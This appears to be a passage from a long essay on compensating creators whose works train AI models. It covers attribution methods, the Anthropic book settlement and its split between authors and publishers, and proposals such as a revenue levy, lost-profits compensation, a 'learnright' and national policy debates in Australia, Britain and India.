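An exact Shapley calculation requires a model for every possible selection of works. Two works need four models, counting the empty selection, and 30 works need more than a billion. Researchers therefore estimate the values by adding works one at a time in a sample of random orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 orders, trains a small stand-in for the real model, and saves results to avoid repeating runs. This is practical for a handful of large data suppliers, but for the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement, 64 orders would mean up to 31 million training runs.

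Other shortcuts give up some detail. *Fast-DataShapley* groups works and treats each group as one contributor. This could help divide money between a newspaper archive and a publisher's romance list, but not among the individual romances. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) avoids retraining image generators altogether. It deals with contributors whose names or brands are attached to the training pictures, so it suits a well-known illustrator better than someone who once posted an unlabelled holiday photograph.

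Few of these methods have been properly tested on a leading model, because the obvious test is to retrain the model without the works and check the prediction. According to *ANML*, a gradient method called TRAK runs about 100 times faster than comparable ones and works on models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model. Some open models are now more than a thousand times larger than BERT. Wührl and colleagues describe attribution as "still largely unsolved", and outsiders cannot check it on commercial models whose training data is secret.

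Paying people by a score also gives somebody a reason to influence it. Using a very small model, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer's ordinary choices can reduce what authors receive under such a scheme, while the model still imitates their writing. An auditor could perhaps allow for this, but only if the company showed the auditor how it trained the model.

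Word-for-word matching is more dependable. Anyone can search an open corpus for a sentence a chatbot produced, and if it appears in one blog post, the source is fairly clear. But Wührl and colleagues note that matching text cannot trace a writing style, and most of what a chatbot writes does not repeat any single source. They also suggest that a company could pay creators without tracing each answer, under a blanket licence that covers many works at once. Creators who want credit would still need the tracing.

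### Dividing a pool by length

A company could avoid these calculations by paying every work according to its length. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a pool of 5 percent would hold $3.4 billion.

The rest of the calculation is only an illustration, because the 5 percent is an assumption and Anthropic does not publish the size of its corpus. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. The figure for JoyAI-LLM Flash, from 2026, is 20.7 trillion. The table shows what the novelist would receive each year for a 130,000-token novel and for a blog of 500 posts of 1,000 tokens each.

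| Size of corpus | Pay per million tokens | Novel | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | $227 | $29 | $113 |
| 20.7 trillion tokens | $164 | $21 | $82 |
| 36 trillion tokens | $94 | $12 | $47 |

Even if Anthropic handed over its entire revenue, the novel would earn $589 a year if the training corpus were the smallest of these and $246 if it were the largest, which is not enough to live on. The author might receive similar sums from other developers that used the same book. However, running the Anthropic settlement cost about $31 per book, so the expense of finding her could use up the first year's payment.

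Length is also a crude measure of worth. The blog earns nearly four times as much as the novel, although the novel may have taken far longer to write and the model may have learned more from it. An author could increase their share by publishing more words, including words generated by a chatbot. The company could instead pay each time it trains on a passage, which would favour programmers if it repeats code as often as Olmo 3's developers did.

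These figures give some support to the case for payment in kind. Half of American users would give up AI for $11 a month, or $132 a year, which is several times the novel's $29 share of the pool. But the novelist has access to AI anyway, so the $29 would be extra.

### What the writing would have cost

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) base their estimate on labour costs instead of revenue. They estimate what it would have cost to pay people to write the training texts of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

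Their approach would put the cost of writing the novel at $10,000 if the novelist spent 1,000 hours on it and her time was worth $10 an hour. A pro rata pool paying her $29 a year would take about 340 years to pay her that much.

A developer would have to pay the full cost of a novel if no suitable one existed and it had to commission one. But this novel already exists, and the novelist wrote it for readers, whose purchases may have covered some or all of her costs. A developer that is one of 5,000 users could reasonably say that it owes only part of the $10,000. No company could pay the full cost of every text it uses, so a rule that required it would amount to a ban on training with large corpora. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is more useful as a measure of how much labour AI companies get without paying for it. The weakness of a pro rata pool is that it depends on the company's earnings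 rather than the novelist's work. If the company gave its chatbot away, she would get nothing.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to authors so far comes from a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 per book. The amount is the same for every book on the list, regardless of length or genre.

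*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, but the settlement covers only 482,460 works. Duplicates must account for some of the difference. To qualify, a book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, so the novelist's blog could not be included. The copyright owner had to have registered the book with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Many self-published authors and authors abroad never register their books.

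Several people, including authors who had not registered and some Italian publishers, asked the judge to widen the list, but she refused. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people who were not members of the class, and that the court declined to hear them for that reason. Because these objectors gave up no claims, they can in principle still sue.

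The settlement price was based on the law on piracy, not on an estimate of how much the books had contributed to Claude. Judge Alsup had ruled against Anthropic only over the pirated library, so the pirated copies gave the authors most of their bargaining power. American courts can award damages for each work without proof that the owner lost any money, usually from a minimum of $750 up to a maximum of $150,000. For 482,460 works, the total could have been anywhere from about $362 million to $72 billion. Both sides had good reason to avoid a trial, and they settled on roughly four times the minimum.

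A book therefore qualifies if Anthropic downloaded it from one of the pirate libraries, even if the company never trained on it. If Anthropic had bought and scanned a second-hand copy of the same book, the author would have had no piracy claim, although the text would have been just as useful for training. So $3,000 is not the market price of a book for AI training. Faisal comes close to treating it as one by calling it the first court-recognised value for training data, but also says in the same article that the settlement pays for piracy, not training.

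The settlement is not a licence either. Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, including copying for training, but kept any claims about Claude's output and about anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners could opt out and keep their right to sue, and 350 valid requests to do so covered 1,802 works. The owners of roughly 30,000 other works neither claimed payment nor opted out, and most of them have lost their claims over past copying without receiving anything. An owner who would never have agreed to the copying could refuse the money but could not undo the copying.

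Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) sets out the first payment. The authors' lawyers expected the fund to hold about $1.083 billion by mid-November. After they subtracted fees, expenses and a reserve, about $991 million remained, or $2,203.56 for each of the 449,731 claimed works. The court awarded the lawyers $101.6 million in total, just under 7 percent of the settlement.

The first payments began to reach authors in the week of 23 November 2026, as scheduled on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. Anthropic still owes $450 million plus interest, which should add about $930 per work before further costs. Under the agreement, it must pay this by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a large enough fundraising if that comes sooner. According to Faisal, Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November has moved the deadline to about 19 December.

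### Splitting the money with publishers

A self-published author who owns all the rights in her book can keep the whole payment. For most other books, the author and publisher have to divide it. The settlement's default for trade and academic books is an equal split, so a novelist with a commercial publisher would receive about $1,100 from the first payment and perhaps $470 from the next.

Textbooks and other educational works have no default split, and their authors make up about a quarter of the class. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association (TAA) told the court in October 2026 that publishers were often claiming 85 to 95 percent of the payment for these works. The journalist Andrew Albanese reports in *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (2026) that some publishers did so even when the author appeared to be entitled to the full payment, for example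 because the rights in an out-of-print book had returned to the author.

Publishers have a case for more than half of some payments. A textbook publisher may own the copyright outright and pay for the illustrations, fact-checking and much of the editing, and authors' royalties are often a small percentage of sales. If the contract gives the author 10 percent of income from the book, the publisher can argue that the author should get the same share of the settlement payment. But the contracts generally don't cover AI training or legal settlements, as the TAA points out, so it is not obvious that a royalty rate for book sales should determine how compensation for piracy is divided. One large publisher, Macmillan, has since moved to an equal split for educational works, according to TAA's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*.

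Some trade authors have had similar trouble. Strauss (2026), in *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, reports that many authors opened the settlement's website in September and found that their publishers had made incorrect claims on their money. The Authors Guild and other groups have asked publishers to drop their claims on out-of-print books, even if the rights have not formally gone back to the author. They also want publishers to use some of their own share to pay authors who missed out because nobody had registered their books.

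An author who disagrees with her publisher must first try to reach an agreement, with help from the settlement administrator. If that fails, a neutral official appointed by the court decides, and nobody can appeal. This procedure is much easier for a large publisher than for an author. A publisher with 2,000 books on the list has about $6 million at stake and can give the job to its lawyers. An author with one book is arguing about $3,000 at most, and may have lost a contract she signed 20 years ago. A few hours of a lawyer's time could cost more than she would gain, so she may sensibly accept a bad split. The number of disputes therefore probably understates how many authors think their share is unfair.

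Delays can occur even when the author and publisher agree. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained that the administrator still listed seven of her books as disputed after she and her publisher had both told it that they agreed.

At least one company, Wizards of the Coast, is giving its share to the writers, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share on* (2026). The company, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, owns about 400 of the listed works because it hired people to write them under contracts that gave it the copyright. As the legal owner, it could have kept about $3,000 for each work, so the writers depended on its goodwill.

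### Where licence fees go

An AI company that buys a licence normally pays the rightsholder, who may not be the creator. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October 2026 paper on this problem by Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the university. Under European law, developers may have to buy a licence when rightsholders opt out of text and data mining. The European Parliament has defended stronger rules of this kind by appealing to creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko agrees that creators should share in the value of AI, but points out that publishers, record labels and film studios often hold the rights. A law that makes AI companies pay more could enrich those rightsholders and leave "creators themselves with little or nothing".

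Her argument depends on the difference between creators' human rights and copyright. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, protects authors' interests in their own works. Copyright is property that an author can sell, and a record label that buys it does not become the author of the song. So a label that asks for licence fees in the name of creators' human rights still has to show that some of the money will reach the people who made the music. Izyumenko also considers a levy and a payment that the law would reserve for creators, and finds weaknesses in both.

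Publishers can reply that authors benefit indirectly. A publisher with a new source of income may pay larger advances or take a chance on more first novels, and if publishers compete for an author, they may have to offer her part of the licence fee. That is plausible for a bestselling novelist, who can take her next book elsewhere, but less so for someone who published a book in 1998 and has since stopped writing. Wührl and colleagues note that some publishers and platforms dominate their markets, so creators cannot easily move to a competitor that would treat them better.

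Some publishers have asked authors first. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors $2,500 per title to let it license their books to an AI company for three years. Authors could say no, and those who said yes knew what they would receive. The offer came to about $830 a year per title, far more than the pro rata share of a novel. But it covered only selected books that one company particularly wanted, so it is weak evidence of what the same company would pay for every book in print, let alone every blog.

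People who post on platforms are usually in a weaker position than authors with publishers. A novelist's contract normally gives her a percentage of certain kinds of income, and she can argue that licence fees are among them. A plumber who answers questions on a forum has no royalty clause, and the terms of service typically promise no payment. If he deletes his answers in protest, an AI company may still have copies.

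## Proposals to pay creators without asking them

Cash avoids many of the problems of repaying creators with access to AI tools, since even a painter who refuses to use AI can spend money. Lawyers, economists and campaigners have proposed several laws that would make AI companies pay creators for training on their work. Most of these laws would use a liability rule, under which creators would receive money but could not refuse the use of their work.

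Some countries arranged to pay creators without asking their permission long before AI. In 1965 West Germany introduced a charge on recording equipment, because nobody could stop people from taping music at home. The money went to rightsholders through collecting societies, which gather payments for many owners at once. British libraries lend novels without asking the novelists, and a public fund pays the authors a small sum for each loan. Few novelists seem to feel wronged by this. But a library lends a book to be read, as its author intended, whereas a model trained on the book may help produce works that compete with it.

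### A levy on revenue

In 2026 the French AI company Mistral called for a European content levy. The think tank Open Future consulted Mistral, among others, and in November published its own, more detailed design. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) would require companies that sell access in the European Union to models trained on publicly available content to pay a percentage of their EU revenue from model access into a single European fund.

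The charge would depend on where a company sells access to its model, so a developer that trained in Texas would pay the same rate on sales to customers in Lyon as one that trained in Paris. Neither could avoid the levy by moving its data centre. Researchers would owe nothing, and neither would developers who released a model under an open-source licence, but a company that sold access to an open model would have to pay.

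In return, rightsholders would lose the opt-out that European law now gives them for publicly available content. Open Future says they would keep control by deciding who gets access, because the scheme would exclude anything behind a paywall or login, and developers would still need a licence for it. The levy would also not cover retrieval-augmented generation, so existing law would still apply when a chatbot fetched one of the novelist's posts to answer a question.

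A paywall gives creators weaker control than an opt-out. Many bloggers want human readers but no AI crawlers, and a paywall turns away both. It also cannot protect a chapter that a fan has posted on another website, unless the law treats such copies differently.

Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Nobody could waive the right to payment, so a publisher could not make a novelist give it up in a contract. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. The plumber who once answered questions on a commercial forum might still get nothing, since he probably doesn't belong to a collecting society.

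Open Future argues mainly that individual licences can never cover most of the works in a training corpus. Such licences leave out small developers as well as small creators. The European Commission wants creators to earn more and developers to get easier access to works, and Open Future thinks only a collective payment can achieve both.

The design does not yet set a percentage or the size of each share. It also lacks a way to charge companies that use a model without selling access to it. For example, a search engine that writes summaries with its own model may earn a great deal from the model indirectly, and someone would have to estimate how much.

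Although Mistral would have to pay the levy it is asking for, it would gain legal certainty about its training, and its larger American competitors would have to pay on their European sales too.

### Compensation for lost profits

The economist Joshua Gans would make companies pay only when AI has done a creator serious financial harm. Several of his own books were in Books3, a dataset of pirated books that developers used to train language models. He says he cannot tell from this what the books contributed or whether a model lost him a sale.

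*Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the plan that Gans set out that October in the essay "Permission to Learn". Companies could train on any work without asking. Once a model was in use, a creator whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover her lost profits, calculated as what she would have earned if the AI had never existed minus what she actually earned. She could not stop the training or claim statutory damages for training copies. Those damages, which are fixed sums per work, gave authors much of their bargaining power against Anthropic.

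Suppose the novelist earned £28,000 but would have earned £40,000 without AI, a loss of £12,000. If the threshold were £10,000, the company would owe her the full £12,000, but if it were £15,000, she would get nothing.

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses an economic model to argue for applying a copyright rule only after harm has happened. He assumes that a training corpus contains too many works for companies and copyright holders to negotiate over them. If training then requires permission, companies cannot use the works at all, even when the use would do little harm. If copyright gives no protection, creators bear all the harm and may produce less. Gans shows that a rule applied after the harm can be better for society than either of these.

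Suppose a cookery site's recipes would add £20,000 to a model's earnings. Training on them would usually cost the site £1,000 in lost visits, but one time in ten it would cost £100,000.

- If the company needs permission and negotiation is impossible, nobody gets the £20,000.
- If copyright gives no protection, the company keeps the £20,000 and the site loses £10,900 on average.
- If the company has to compensate losses above £10,000, it pays £100,000 one time in ten, or £10,000 on average. It still comes out £10,000 ahead, and the site's average uncompensated loss is only £900.

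The rule is attractive because harm is hard to predict. In the presentation *Copyright Policy Options for Generative AI*, Gans (2024) gave the example of a chatbot that answers questions about the plot and characters of a television series. Some fans might use it to catch up and keep watching, while others might read the ending and cancel their subscription. Under Gans's rule, nobody has to predict which effect will be larger.

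But somebody has to measure the harm once the AI is in use. In the economic model, everyone can see it and the company pays automatically. Brinsa objects that a real novelist would have to pay an expert to prove her loss, out of an income that has already fallen. If a £12,000 claim costs £15,000 to bring, she will not bring it. The company then has less reason to prevent its model from doing harm, because it can expect to pay for very little of that harm. According to Brinsa, Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed".

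Even an author with plenty of money would struggle to prove that AI had reduced her sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues had sales figures for thousands of novels but could not separate the effect of AI from changes in readers' tastes. One author's sales would be much weaker evidence, since her latest book may have been worse than her earlier ones. If several companies' models had contributed to her loss, a court would also have to divide the damages among the companies.

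The threshold keeps small claims out of court, but small losses can add up. If 10,000 authors each lost £5,000 and the threshold were £10,000 per author, the company would owe nothing for a total loss of £50 million. A collecting society could bring a joint claim for them only if the law let it add their losses together.

Brinsa also worries that the half of the plan that favours AI companies could take effect without the half that pays creators. A court could rule that training is fair use, but only Congress could create the new right to compensation. Gans has already submitted his argument to the court hearing the lawsuits that The New York Times and the Authors Guild brought against OpenAI, and in October OpenAI quoted his brief among 20 filings that support fair use. Brinsa does not think Gans wants this outcome, since Gans argues for payment and supports licences where bargaining is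 practical.

Gans intends the rule to apply while licensing markets are still developing. Brinsa would write that limit into the law, so that a court would judge a model trained in 2028 by the licences available in 2028. Otherwise, developers could keep using a lack of licences as an excuse after licences had become available.

### Payment based on the company's gain

The legal scholars Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan argued in 2025 that creators could rely on the law of unjust enrichment, under which someone who gains unfairly at another person's expense may have to give up the gain. For example, if a bank pays £500 into your account by mistake, you have to return it even though you did nothing wrong.

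Gans starts from what the creator lost, while unjust enrichment starts from what the company gained. The table shows how much difference this could make to three creators. The figures are based on a £10,000 threshold for lost profits and the unrealistic assumption that a court could measure exactly how much each person's work added to the company's earnings.

| Creator | Added to the company's earnings | Lost because of AI | Paid for lost profits | Paid from the company's gain |
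|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a recipe site | £500 | £50,000 | £50,000 | £500 |
| Novelist | £20 | £6,000 | £0 | £20 |
| Retired plumber | £5 | £0 | £0 | £5 |

The owner of the recipe site would much prefer compensation for lost profits. The plumber, who has no income left to lose, could be paid only from the company's gain. But £5 would not cover the cost of claiming it, and no existing attribution method could reliably establish that figure for a leading commercial model.

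An unjust enrichment claim is somewhat closer to the consent objection than a levy is. The company's gain is supposedly unjust at least partly because it used the works without permission, so a company that had agreed terms with the plumber would owe him nothing more. However, he still could not stop the training and could only ask for money afterward.

To get around the rule Gordon described about unrequested benefits, creators would probably have to stress that the developer copied their works. But in the United States, federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, so a claim that is really about copying may fail.

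### Proposals that keep a right to refuse

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, by Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting, proposes an alternative to levies and compulsory licences. Its "learnright" would be a property rule, giving copyright holders an exclusive right to license their works for AI training.

*Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, from rightstech, describes a right that owners would opt into by registering their works. Developers would need permission for registered works. Specialised agents would reduce the number of negotiations. One might represent many of the large news publishers, and another a group of fiction writers. Congress could create the right without waiting for courts to decide whether training is fair use. The courts could take a long time, since Tech Policy Press counted 87 copyright lawsuits against AI companies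 in the United States by March 2026, almost twice as many as Lee had counted the previous July.

A learnright would help only the creators who registered their work. Many authors missed out on the Anthropic settlement because nobody had registered their books in time, and bloggers and forum posters would be even less likely to register. The right would belong to the copyright holder, so a publisher could license a book that its author wanted to withhold.

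Earlier, in 2024, Pasquale and the legal scholar Haochen Sun proposed a different combination. Copyright owners would have a simple way to opt out, and AI companies would pay a levy for using the works of owners who did not. A painter who objects to AI could withdraw her pictures, while a translator who mainly wants the money could leave his work in and be paid.

People who have never heard of an opt-out usually lose both control over their work and any payment for it. Under Pasquale and Sun's plan, they would still lose control, but a fund would owe them some payment. The plan would therefore address payment for nearly everyone, but permission only for those who know how to object. As with other opt-outs, objections would mostly affect future models.

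### Australia's search for a paid licence

Australia has come close to choosing between these approaches. On 26 October 2025 its government ruled out a text and data mining exception. Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025) reported that the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which advises the government, would meet the next day to discuss a paid collective licence for AI. The group would also study how copyright applies to AI-generated material and, according to Mallesons, a possible small-claims forum for copyright disputes.

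According to LexBlog, the consultation paper that followed set out three options for licensing. The government could leave licences to the market, create a compulsory statutory licence, or set up a scheme run by collecting societies.

Australia already has a statutory licence for schools. It permits a teacher to copy part of a book for her class without asking the author, who cannot refuse but must be compensated. A statutory licence for AI would let a developer train on the book on similar terms.

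An extended collective licence gives owners more say. A collecting society that represents many owners of one kind of work, such as television programmes, negotiates a price with the user. The law then extends the agreement to owners who never joined the society, so a developer can license a whole category of works through one negotiation. Those owners can normally opt out, but only if they know about the agreement.

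The first responses differed. In December 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's advisory body on economic policy, concluded that nothing currently justified changing copyright law. ARIA (2025), which represents record companies, welcomed the Commission's finding that licensing markets were already developing. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, supported extended collective licensing as a compromise between developers' need for efficient access and owners' control over their work.

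According to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026), the government repeated in its response that it was not considering a mining exception. That did not rule out a paid licence. *Urgent calls from creatives for AI protection under copyright* (McNamara, 2026) reports that in May the union for journalists, actors and other creative workers asked for "equitable remuneration", a right to payment that creators could not sign away.

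In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to settle the matter when he insisted that artists should control the use and price of their work and added, "Anything less, is theft." *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* (Jenke, 2026) reports that the head of ARIA took this as a clear message that AI companies should "get on with licensing".

Meanwhile, AI companies were asking for certainty about copyright before they invested in Australia. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* explains that scraping or copying works without permission usually infringes copyright there, because Australia has no broad fair use exception. Anthropic had made certainty about copyright a condition of a large investment, though it had not asked for an exemption.

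By September reporters had learned that ministers were considering ways to let training go ahead. News Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' association that wrote to Albanese with other groups in October, summarised two reported options. One would protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals with rightsholders. The other was an extended collective licence. Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members range from individual artists to large media businesses, sent its own letter in November. It listed the options as statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas, and accused the government of reversing its position.

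The accusation is fair if one takes Albanese's July statement literally. Artists control neither the use nor the price of their work under a statutory licence, and he had called that theft. An extended collective licence is easier to reconcile with his statement because owners can opt out and a collecting society negotiates for those who stay.

A quota would probably be worst for small creators. If a developer gained protection after signing 50 licences, it could sign them all with large publishers and then train on everybody else's work without paying. Even if a novelist's publisher were one of the 50, the developer could use her blog for free, unless the law also required a contribution to a fund.

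Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August. In October the committee advised the government to review copyright settings, noting that companies overseas were training models on Australian work without compensating its creators. One of its chairs, the opposition senator Jonno Duniam, told reporters that copyright holders needed control and "of course" compensation, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

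The committee's final report, released on 24 November, recommends a mechanism to make payment easier to enforce, with penalties for companies that do not comply, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) notes that the report does not explain how the mechanism would work. The report also recommends that developers disclose more about their training data. None of this is law, and the government expects to publish draft legislation early in 2027.

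The recommendation on payment applies to companies that train large language models in Australia. A developer that trained in Texas and sold its chatbot in Sydney might therefore owe nothing. Open Future's levy would avoid this problem because it depends on where the company sells.

Four days before the report appeared, Shine Lawyers announced that it was investigating a possible class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that the two developments are hard to reconcile. A payment scheme assumes that a company may train on a work if it pays, while the class action would argue that the company needed permission first.

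### Why creators' organisations object to being paid

The News Media Alliance and its co-signatories object that a fund would let developers take works without permission and leave owners to opt out through registries or robots.txt. They also think a fund would lower licence prices and destroy a growing licensing market. The Digital Creators Coalition adds that creators would get a tiny fraction of what their works are worth, and that the plans would breach Australia's treaty obligations.

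The complaint about price makes sense for a large rightsholder. Suppose a newspaper's archive is worth £1 million to an AI company, and the newspaper would accept anything above £200,000. If the company needs permission, the two might agree on £600,000. If the law lets the company train on the archive without permission and the newspaper's share of a fund is £50,000, the company has no reason to offer £600,000.

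By contrast, nobody is going to negotiate with the novelist for her blog, so if the fund would pay her £20 a year for it, she gains £20. The law could therefore take a lot of income from large publishers and give a little to each of a great many bloggers. This may partly explain why trade associations oppose such a law so strongly, although individual artists can have different reasons.

Supporters of a fund base their case on these small creators. *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, published in *The Strategist*, a site run by an Australian security think tank, proposes a scheme of permits and a fund that the government could adjust as the technology changed. It argues that creators would get more money and stronger control than direct negotiation is likely to give them. It also argues that hosting the training of leading models would help national security,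 which gives Australia, but not an illustrator, a reason to support the scheme.

Screenrights surveyed its members and found that those open to licensing their works for AI often felt they lacked the resources or ability to do it. This is some evidence that small owners need help. A collective licence would suit these members, but members who did not want to license at all would need a reliable way to opt out.

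The two sides also disagree about whether there is a licensing market that a fund could destroy. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, told the committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Supporters of a fund could use this as evidence that voluntary licensing has failed. APRA AMCOS thinks the companies need to explain why they have not asked, and it gives its own answer in the title of its response to the final report, *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*.

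APRA AMCOS has a point, because companies are unlikely to buy licences while they expect the government to give them a cheaper alternative. Permanently ruling out a fund might lead some of them to negotiate, but mostly with large rightsholders and collecting societies. A developer that can train abroad under a more permissive law might not negotiate at all.

Creators and rightsholders do not always want the same things either. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) lists the Australian Society of Authors and ARIA among the supporters of "Not theirs to take", APRA's campaign against the government's plans, but a right to refuse would mean different things to the two organisations' members. A record label could use it to get a better price, whereas a singer who had sold her copyright to the label could not use it at all. In *Artists need copyright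 plus in the age of AI*, Bowrey argues that copyright does not equip artists and copyright owners equally to respond to AI, and that artists need additional protection. The union's proposal for equitable remuneration would give the singer money that the label could not take, but it would not give her a right to refuse.

One way to separate objections about money from objections about consent is to imagine a payment ten times larger. A newspaper that already sells licences would probably drop its opposition at some price, and so might a translator who mainly wants to replace lost income. A novelist who does not want her work in a model probably would not, because a larger fund would not answer her complaint about permission.

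### Britain and India

The British government stopped favouring an unpaid copyright exception but did not adopt a paid one. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, it preferred to let companies train on works unless rightsholders opted out. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest. Of the people who answered the consultation's online questionnaire, 88 percent wanted to require a licence in every case and 3 percent supported the government's option. Campaigners had encouraged people to respond, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference, which left the existing law in place. British creators kept their legal right to refuse commercial training in the United Kingdom, but gained no new way to find out when their work is used or to be paid for that use.

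In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's commerce ministry proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and copyright owners could not refuse. Once a company made money from a model, it would pay a share of its revenue to a central organisation, which would distribute the royalties. A government-appointed body would set the rate.

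The Indian committee rejected an opt-out largely to protect small creators, who may not know they can opt out and cannot check whether companies respect their choice. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, sat on the committee and dissented. It wanted a text and data mining exception with an opt-out, which would have given creators more power to refuse than the committee's proposal, but no payment.

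The plan was set out in a working paper for consultation, and it would require a change to India's copyright law. Creators who do not belong to a collecting society could still claim royalties, but they would have to register their works first. A blogger in Mumbai who never heard about the register would lose the right to refuse the use of their work for AI training and receive no royalties.
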